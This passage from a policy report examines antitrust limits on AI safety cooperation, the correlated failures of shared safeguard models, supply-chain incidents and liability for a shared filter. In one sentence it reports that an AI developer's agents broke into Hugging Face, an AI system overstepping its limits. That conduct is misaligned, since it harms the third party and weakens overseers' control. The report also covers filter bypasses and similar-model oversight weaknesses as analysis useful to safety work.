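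Most of this pressure falls on companies that use AI, and it reaches frontier developers only if those companies ask them for evidence. Insurers also can't cover the largest risks. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay about $10 million if the failures are unrelated, but it would owe $1 billion if every customer used the same model and that model failed everywhere at once. Insurers might therefore charge more when their customers all depend on one model or filter, even if that component is the safest available.

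## What competition law lets rivals agree on

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete. It can limit shared safety standards because an agreement between developers about safety can also be an agreement about what to sell and when. The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

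### Two ways to judge an agreement

Some agreements are illegal outright, or "per se". Rivals break the law just by agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. A court won't consider their reasons, and executives can go to prison.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by keeping out a rival. The companies must then show a benefit, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

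Safety benefits may not be enough to justify an agreement that restricts competition. In the 1970s, a professional society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably stops courts from weighing lost competition against other benefits. If so, developers would have to show that a safety agreement helps competition, perhaps by making models easier for customers to compare.

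| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Weighed by effects, and usually lawful | Discussing release dates, prices or customers as well |
| Use a common test | Weighed by effects, and usually lawful | A test that favours its authors' models |
| Require a common safeguard before release | Weighed by effects, with an uncertain result | Shutting out rivals, or stopping members from doing more |
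| Delay releases together | Possibly illegal outright | Having no purpose except the delay |

Sharing information about a jailbreak is fairly safe under competition law because each developer remains free to sell whatever it likes. The risk comes from what else their staff discuss. For example, an engineer who mentions that the fix will delay the next model by a month has revealed information about its release date. Using a common test is also fairly safe if each developer decides for itself how to respond to the results.

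A required safeguard limits what members can sell. It may also have large fixed costs, which small developers find hardest to pay. A court would probably ask whether outsiders could get the safeguard on fair terms and whether something less restrictive would have worked.

A joint delay is the hardest kind of agreement to defend. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a promise to slow down together as a limit on output, and that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to limit output. An agreement to pay for safety research together is much easier to defend if each developer sets its own timetable.

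Some proposals fit more than one row of the table. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that developers in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need particular safety certificates before its developer continued. This is a safeguard requirement for a developer that already has the certificates, but a delay for one that can't get them.

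### How carmakers shared pollution controls and delayed them

The American car industry shows how sharing can slow progress on safety. In 1955, members of the Automobile Manufacturers Association agreed to share their pollution-control patents for free. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing to develop cleaner cars.

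According to the government, the companies had agreed to install new devices only on a common date, and not to seek publicity by announcing a solution before the others. In 1961, some were willing to fit all their 1962 models with a device that captured engine fumes. The group allegedly agreed to wait until the 1963 models everywhere except California, which had its own smog programme.

In 1964, the carmakers told California that they couldn't control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which would have forced the carmakers to buy other companies' equipment for their 1966 models. The carmakers soon announced that they could have their own systems ready for 1966.

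The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the evidence. But such an arrangement would tend to cause delay. A carmaker that found a better device would have to give it to its rivals, so it had less reason to look for one. It also wouldn't look slow if it did nothing, because everyone else was waiting too.

A common adoption date keeps any one AI developer from falling behind, as in Gan's model of the AI race, but such a date was central to the government's complaint in the carmakers' case. A safety standard written by market leaders should therefore set a deadline for installing a filter, but leave members free to install it earlier, build a better one and advertise it.

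The comparison is imperfect because the carmakers allegedly delayed the safeguard, while Amodei wants to delay the dangerous product until the safeguards are ready. His reason is much better, but the law may treat both as agreements to compete less.

### How steel companies packed a standards meeting

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that lists the acceptable kinds. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law, so unlisted conduit is very hard to sell.

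In 1980, Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it to the code. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then went to a vote at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies argued that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. But they also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote.

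The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted against it, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law automatically triples.

Allied argued that it had been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code. American law protects companies that lobby a government together, even if they want to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court ruled that this protection didn't cover Allied, because it had a financial interest in the result and had helped decide it inside a private body. Allied had broken none of the association's rules, so members of a standards body can't assume that obeying its rules will protect them. The body also needs rules that prevent this kind of vote-packing.

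A developer of open-weight models could one day be in Indian Head's position. Suppose the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI required developers to monitor all use of their models, which is impossible once anyone can download them. There might be a good safety reason for the rule, but the authority's founders could defend it more easily if independent experts had voted on it and open-weight developers had been able to object. It would also help if the standard specified a result, such as the share of attacks a system must stop, and let developers choose how to meet it.

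Refusing to deal with companies outside the standard adds to the legal risk. In 1961, the Supreme Court let a gas burner manufacturer sue a gas industry association that had denied the burner its seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that the tests weren't objective and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. If the big cloud companies agreed to host only models with the Authority's certificate, an excluded developer could make a similar complaint.

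### The request for an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down until safety work catches up. He wrote that the government didn't have to take part in developers' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

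Three days later, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to an analysis on Mondaq. In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out. Ferguson's remark makes sense if the same companies can both write costly rules and agree on how fast they compete. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse.

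AI companies may also have expanded their request well beyond permission to talk. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes them approaching both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Two Biden administration officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws can already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal.

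Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, also thought current law left enough room. He offered to meet anyone at a frontier developer who had a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

These officials are probably right about shared vulnerabilities and common tests. But Amodei also wants limits on the pace of development, which current law may well forbid. Developers that want a joint slowdown need an exemption or a law, and the officials seem to be refusing one because they don't want rivals to agree to slow down.

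The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, over Ferguson's objection. By July 2026 they were already working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). As of early December, there is no public sign of a new version or of separate guidance on AI safety. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance.

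### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that used to be xAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July statement by senior employees of several developers. The employees wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global slowdown. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, as OpenAI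 did when it paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The plaintiffs would have difficulty proving that there was an agreement, because four executives can support an idea in public without promising each other anything. They would also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would similarly need evidence that they would have had better models by now without the agreement.

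There is no public ruling yet on whether the companies in the AI antitrust class action broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other companies and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By mid-November the judge had refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

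### Legal routes for cooperation

Developers that want more certainty can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In 2000, for example, the department told a research institute for the electricity industry that it didn't plan to challenge an exchange of information about cyberattacks. The department can change its mind, and a letter doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing, although a court may find the letter's reasoning persuasive.

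In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the FTC issued a policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. It said that companies in any industry were unlikely to have antitrust problems if they shared technical details of threats, such as malware signatures, and left out prices, costs and business plans. Sharing jailbreaks fits this description quite well, but sharing release dates doesn't, because they are part of a company's business plans.

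The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is stronger because, as a statute, it binds courts. It exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences for cybersecurity purposes, but it doesn't cover information about future competitive plans. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research by frontier developers, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. The exemption probably covers information about a jailbreak that helps someone break into a computer, though it is more doubtful whether it covers one that produces instructions for a biological weapon. The Act has an expiry date and lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, so developers need to check that it is in force.

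The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects by their effects. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, they also avoid triple damages. If 20 million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and a court found that an agreement made their subscriptions worth 5% less, the damages would be $240 million with this protection and $720 million without it. But the Act excludes agreements that limit output. Felstead suggests changing it to allow temporary limits in response to specific dangers.

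Congress extended the same protection to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of different groups, try to reach consensus and let people appeal. The law protects the body but not the companies that take part in it, so even if the Standards Authority qualified, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could still face triple damages. A body that three market leaders control might not qualify.

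| Route | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A Justice Department case, while its view stays the same | Lawsuits by customers, rivals and states |
| 2014 policy statement | Federal agencies' objections to sharing technical threat data | The same lawsuits |
| 2015 cybersecurity Act | Antitrust claims over cyber threat information | Dangers unrelated to cybersecurity, and competitive plans |
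| Joint research Act | Outright illegality and triple damages | Limits on output |
| 2004 standards law | The same, for the standards body | Claims against the companies that take part |

Developers can also jointly ask the government to order a slowdown. The protection that Allied failed to get would cover this request. If Congress then banned the release of a certain kind of model until a set date, developers would be obeying a law and wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

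Informal support from officials doesn't offer the same protection. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and argued that government employees had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. The White House accord of September 2026 therefore doesn't exempt its signatories from antitrust law, even though the president signed it.

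### The European rule

The European Union also bans agreements between rivals that restrict competition, but its treaty contains a general exception. An agreement is legal if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard normally doesn't breach the ban if anyone affected can help write it, the process is transparent, nobody has to follow it and everyone can use it on fair terms.

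The Commission doesn't need to find a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that an official recently confirmed, in connection with pricing software, that coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information is enough.

Europe has had a case similar to the American carmakers'. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies were allowed to work together on technical questions, such as how drivers would refill the tank of cleaning fluid. They broke the law when they also agreed on the size of the tank and how far a car could go between refills. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treat a minimum standard as a promise not to exceed it.

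### Whether antitrust has blocked safety cooperation

Developers have worried about antitrust law for some time. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked the US government in a 2024 submission for guidance on what safety cooperation is allowed. He thinks fear of an investigation can deter companies even from cooperation that would prove legal.

But rivals have cooperated a lot without an exemption. They exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum and have tested each other's models, and more than one company has let METR work inside it. They kept cooperating after the subscribers sued. Eleven days later, all four companies signed the White House accord and agreed to keep meeting about standards.

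Felstead points out that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, perhaps because they feared more scrutiny if they exchanged unreleased ones. But companies also have a commercial reason to hide an unreleased model from their closest rival. That explains the choice at least as well, and an antitrust exemption wouldn't have removed that reason.

The fear is more reasonable for agreements about release dates or the speed of development, since those could be illegal. The fear may also have grown in 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson has opened an investigation into whether several leading AI companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. A company under investigation may not want to show the same agency its plans for working with rivals. But Ferguson is also a vice chair of the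 task force that helped set the accord's deadlines, so the FTC seems unlikely to attack the minimum standards the companies are writing for the accord.

Antitrust law is a weak reason not to share jailbreaks, filters or tests. A developer that still finds the risk too high can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan, which would cost far less than a lawsuit.

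## One flaw in many products, and who can fix it

Developers have a better reason than antitrust law to hesitate before sharing a filter. If five chatbots depend on the same filter, an attack that gets past it works on all five, and their developers may have to wait for someone else to fix the filter.

### Five safeguards or one

Suppose five developers each build their own safeguard, and each safeguard has a 2% chance of failing seriously in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one safeguard fails is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If the developers share one equally reliable safeguard, both chances are 2%.

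| | Five separate safeguards | One shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer unprotected | 9.6% | 2% |
| All five unprotected | 3 in a billion | 2% |
| Average number unprotected | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sharing is better in the weakest-link case, when an attacker needs only one weak developer. A shared safeguard may fail more than 2% of the time, because breaking it opens five products and that makes it a more attractive target. But sharing still leaves this attacker worse off as long as the safeguard fails less than 9.6% of the time.

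Pooled money can also make the shared safeguard more reliable. Five developers that would each have spent $2 million a year on their own safeguards can together spend $10 million a year on one. If that cut the chance of failure to 0.5%, the average number of unprotected developers would fall from 0.1 to 0.025.

Variety is better when harm grows faster than the number of failures. If one chatbot's filter breaks and blocks every medical question, doctors can use another chatbot, but they can't if all five break together. Suppose the harm is the square of the number of failures, so one failure does 1 unit of harm and five do 25. Separate safeguards then lead to an average of 0.108 units of harm a year, and a shared one leads to 0.5 (25 × 0.02). The shared safeguard would have to fail less than 0.43% of the time to be better, so even the $10 million version isn't quite good enough.

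These results change a lot if the safeguards share a weakness. If half of each safeguard's 2% risk of failure comes from a flaw that all five share, the chance that all five fail is about 1%, roughly three million times higher than if they failed independently.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Most new safeguards are language models, so they may well share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

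| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

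Some of this agreement probably has causes other than shared flaws. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models are likely to agree more often than if they guessed at random. Answer keys also contain errors, so two good models may agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use language models to choose applicants for interview, a task closer to filtering. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers making unrelated choices, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If filters behaved like this, an attack that got past one would have a good chance of getting past many others.

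*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their score is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

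Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. The mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. In a second experiment, nine models judged other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Meta model's. A filter that resembles the chatbot it checks might be too lenient in the same way.

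Neither study tested safeguards against attackers, and both used models that are now old. And a model that gets a chemistry question wrong can still recognise a request for a chemical weapon. But some overlap between safeguards is likely, since Nvidia built its safeguards partly with rivals' models.

A second filter is much less useful when it misses many of the same attacks as the first. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If the second filter instead misses 40% of the attacks that get past the first, 2% get past both.

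Five developers that train similar models on similar data therefore lose less variety by sharing a safeguard than the first calculation suggests. They could regain some of it if each added a very different check, such as simple rules or human review of risky accounts. Suppose each developer's own check fails 10% of the time, independently of the shared safeguard and the other checks. The chance that at least one developer is unprotected then falls from 2% to 0.8%, and the chance that all five are unprotected falls to 1 in 5 million. However, customers would get false alarms from both the shared safeguard and the developer's own check.

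### Unsafe code that spread by copying

Developers can also share a flaw unintentionally. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how one spread through model-serving software, the programs that run a model on a company's computers and return its answers. In 2024, Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack handled messages from other computers unsafely, which could let an attacker run code on the server. It then found nearly the same mistake in several competing projects. Programmers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes whole files. One file in the SGLang project began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and vLLM had the flaw too.

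| Project | What its maintainers did |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Fixed it in October 2024 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a security check in May 2025 |
| vLLM | Left it in an old part of the program that is off by default |
| Modular's Max Server | Fixed it in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Had not fixed it when Oligo published its report |

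Oligo sells protection against this kind of flaw, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but public records support much of its account. The vulnerability database GCVE (2024) confirms Meta's flaw and the fix. Nvidia's entry in GCVE (2025) describes an attacker with local access to the server, a narrower danger than Oligo's report suggests. Oligo also lists vLLM's flaw as fixed. But according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an official US record, the maintainers decided not to repair the old code because that would have required extensive changes, and told anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network.

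SGLang continued to have similar problems. In March 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, described several that version 0.5.10 fixed. It reported more in May and another in July. Each time, there was no patch and the maintainers hadn't replied. The maintainers had started to replace the unsafe method throughout the program, but it was still the default. According to Oligo, SGLang lists xAI, Nvidia and Google Cloud among its adopters.

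The flaw spread to these projects through copied code, so it had to be fixed in each one separately. When Meta fixed its code, the other projects stayed vulnerable until their own maintainers noticed. If they had all used one maintained library, a single fix could have reached them all.

### When the update is the attack

A common library can spread a malicious update just as efficiently. LiteLLM is a free library that lets an application use models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that its maintainers used. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials they needed to publish new versions of LiteLLM. A shared AI safeguard, like Trivy, is meant to make software safer, but attackers could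 exploit it in a similar way.

PyPI distributes most Python software, and its *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted about 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. The number of downloads isn't the number of victims, because automated systems often install the same library many times. On any of these counts, the attack moved much faster than most companies could respond. FutureSearch notes that people discovered the malware because it had a bug, so a more careful attacker might have had longer.

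Whether a company installed a bad version depended largely on whether it had pinned LiteLLM, that is, told its software to use a particular version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took the latest version. Of the 2,337 published packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88% allowed the malicious versions. Customers using LiteLLM's official ready-made server package were safe because it pinned its components.

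Users could also go back to an earlier version. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the maintainers and an outside firm found no sign of tampering in the last 20 versions. But going back didn't disable stolen passwords and keys, so each affected company had to find and replace its own.

The attack also reached AI developers through a supplier. Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Some of that data may have revealed how Mercor's clients train their models, but no one has publicly confirmed how much leaked.

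Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Yet by July, Mercor was in talks with investors at twice its previous valuation, even though it had lost Meta as a client because of the breach, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). Fear of losing customers may therefore give a fast-growing supplier little reason to improve its security.

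### Who can change a shared component

Before a shared safeguard fails, whoever maintains it needs to settle who writes the policy it enforces, who approves changes, who holds the keys for publishing them, who warns adopters, and who can restore an earlier version. The answers depend on how the companies share the safeguard.

| | Vendor that pushes updates | Open project that adopters install | Project owned by a foundation |
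|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The vendor, though customers may adjust it | Each adopter, if the component accepts written policies | The same, perhaps with a common default |
| Approval | The vendor | The maintainers, then each adopter | The same, under published rules |
| Publishing keys | The vendor | Often a few individuals | The maintainers or the foundation |
| Warnings | The vendor, which knows its customers | Public notices, since nobody has a full list of users | The same, plus direct messages to members |
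| Restoring an old version | The vendor, and sometimes the customer | Each adopter | Each adopter |

A safeguard model with open weights is especially hard to repair. OpenAI can publish a better version of gpt-oss-safeguard, but it can't replace the copies people have downloaded. Attackers can also practise on their own copy without anyone noticing. An adopter may be able to stop a new attack by rewording its policy. If that doesn't work, someone has to retrain the model, and each adopter then has to test the new version and choose its threshold again.

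One stolen publishing key can be enough to infect everyone who uses the component. Suppose five maintainers can each publish an update alone, and each has a 1% chance of having their key stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one key is stolen is 4.9%. If every update needs two maintainers' keys, the chance that thieves steal enough keys to publish one falls to about 0.1%. This assumes that the thefts are unrelated. If all five maintainers use the same compromised scanner, requiring a second key may not help.

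Adopters can protect themselves from bad updates by waiting. PyPI suggests a delay, such as three days, which would have been more than enough to avoid the malicious versions of LiteLLM. But waiting also delays repairs. Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious and would cost an adopter $500,000, while one in 50 fixes a flaw that costs $10,000 for each day it stays open. Waiting three days saves an average of $500 per update but costs an average of $600. The adopter does better if it installs urgent security fixes immediately and delays everything else, as PyPI recommends. But it needs a reliable way to tell which updates are urgent, because an attacker could describe a malicious one as a security fix.

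Open projects are weak at warning their users. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can tell each other about a jailbreak, but most companies that download a safeguard aren't members. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a group of industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked better sharing of threats and incidents as the second most important way to improve AI security.

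### Heartbleed and slow repairs

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, shows how long repairs can take when every adopter has to install them. Many websites used OpenSSL, a free library, to encrypt their traffic, and the flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory that could contain passwords and keys. Researchers disclosed it in April 2014, about two years after the first release that contained it.

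*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were initially vulnerable. Most of them installed the fix quickly, but about 3% were still vulnerable almost two months later. Attackers might also have stolen the keys behind sites' security certificates, but only about 10% of the sites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure replaced their certificates in the following month.

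The researchers also tested direct warnings. They contacted the operators of a randomly chosen half of the servers that were still vulnerable, and these operators were 47% more likely to install the fix than the others. Keeping a list of adopters' security contacts would be an easy way to get some of this benefit for a shared AI safeguard.

OpenSSL had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer, even though some of the world's richest companies relied on it. Within weeks of the disclosure, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and others promised $3.9 million over three years to a Linux Foundation fund for important open-source software. Some of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The companies had been free riding in the way Varian describes, and they stopped only after seeing how much a failure could harm them.

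Some adopters also made their own versions of OpenSSL, including Google (BoringSSL) and the OpenBSD project (LibreSSL). The right to copy a project lets dissatisfied adopters develop it separately and adds some variety, but each copy needs people to maintain it, as SGLang's history shows.

### CrowdStrike and fast mistakes

A vendor that controls updates can repair a flaw quickly, but it can also break every customer's system within minutes. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers couldn't start properly, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

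Customers could postpone new versions of Falcon itself. But the faulty file was an update to how Falcon detects threats, and CrowdStrike sent those to everyone at once to protect customers from new attacks quickly. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the computers and stopped when it noticed the crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

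The maker of a hosted AI filter faces the same choice when it learns of a new jailbreak. Releasing a fix in stages leaves some adopters exposed for longer, but a simultaneous release could make every product refuse harmless requests. Adopters also need to decide beforehand what their products should do if the filter stops working. A recipe chatbot could probably run without it for an hour, but a model that can help with cyberattacks shouldn't. A developer could also switch to a weaker model during an outage, as Anthropic already does for flagged cybersecurity requests.

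CrowdStrike's dispute with Delta Air Lines shows how little of a customer's losses a vendor may have agreed to cover. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at over $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of Delta's figure. Delta sued in October 2024, accusing CrowdStrike of gross negligence, a more serious kind of carelessness to which the cap might not apply. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead, including the gross negligence claim.

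CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own systems for its slow recovery, and other airlines with the same problem did recover faster. An adopter can therefore limit its losses by preparing for a failure it can't prevent. But a vendor that expects to pay at most $10 million for a $500 million failure has less reason to pay for careful testing.

### What a foundation changes

By 2025, OpenAI and Google had adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, so both depended on a standard that a competitor owned. That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation. OpenAI says the foundation's supporters include Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Bloomberg and Cloudflare.

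The move changed the protocol's ownership more than its daily management. The foundation's board decides how to spend money and which projects to accept, while the protocol's existing maintainers still make the technical decisions. Competitors no longer have to worry that Anthropic will change the licence or abandon the project, but they still need to persuade the maintainers to change the design.

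A foundation could own a shared safeguard's code and model weights, pay people to maintain them, and keep the list of security contacts, while each adopter wrote its own policy. Rivals might trust this safeguard more than one that a single company among them could change without asking the others.

Foundation ownership alone wouldn't make repairs faster, because adopters would still have to install each fix. It could slow repairs down if a committee of competitors had to approve every fix first. The foundation would do better to let a few maintainers from different companies release an emergency fix together and have the committee review it afterwards.

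## Who is liable when a shared component fails

An emergency fix doesn't compensate people hurt before it arrived. Suppose a developer called Alder runs a chatbot and screens requests with a safeguard model from its rival, Birch. A user asks how to make a poisonous gas but words it as a question about cleaning. Birch's model rates the request harmless, Alder's chatbot answers it, and the gas injures the user's neighbour. The neighbour loses $3 million in medical bills and income and can claim another $1 million for pain and suffering. A standards body had recommended the test that Birch's model passed, and a certifier had approved Alder's chatbot.

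The user is liable but probably doesn't have $4 million, so the neighbour will look for a company that does. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts have decided very few AI cases like this one, so for now the best guides are older cases about tugboats, car wheels, blood and airbags.

### What the developer owes

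Injury claims in the United States depend mostly on state law. The neighbour could argue that Alder was negligent, meaning it fell below the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects. They could also bring a product liability claim, which focuses on whether the product was defective.

Alder can't escape liability just because Birch made the filter. In 1916, New York's highest court held Buick liable to Donald MacPherson, whose car collapsed when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and MacPherson had no contract with Buick because he had bought the car from a dealer. The court held Buick responsible anyway because an inspection could have revealed the bad wood. By the same reasoning, Alder should have tested Birch's filter before relying on it.

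Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Alder's best argument is probably that the user committed a crime. Courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's deliberate act, unless the company could have foreseen it. But Alder installed a filter to stop requests like this one, so it can hardly argue that it never expected any.

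### Radios on tugboats

Alder might also argue that it did as much as other developers do, but a case about two tugs shows why that may not be enough. In March 1928, two coal barges going from Virginia to New York sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs pulling them had no working radios, so their masters missed a forecast that would have led them to take shelter. The tugs' owner argued that most companies didn't supply radios either.

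In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held a tug owner liable for coal lost at sea because its tugs lacked working radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Lawyers often cite the case for the rule that common practice is no defence, but the facts were a little more favourable to the cargo owners than that rule suggests, because one tug company did supply radios and there was no settled custom. The barges were also leaky, so the court held tug and barge jointly liable.

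Safeguard models resemble those radios in that several are free and some need little computing power. A developer with no filter would be in a weak legal position even if many of its competitors had none either.

Alder had a filter, so the neighbour would have to show that Alder should have done more, such as adding a second check. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A developer makes the same comparison when deciding whether to adopt a filter, except that Hand's version also counts other people's losses.

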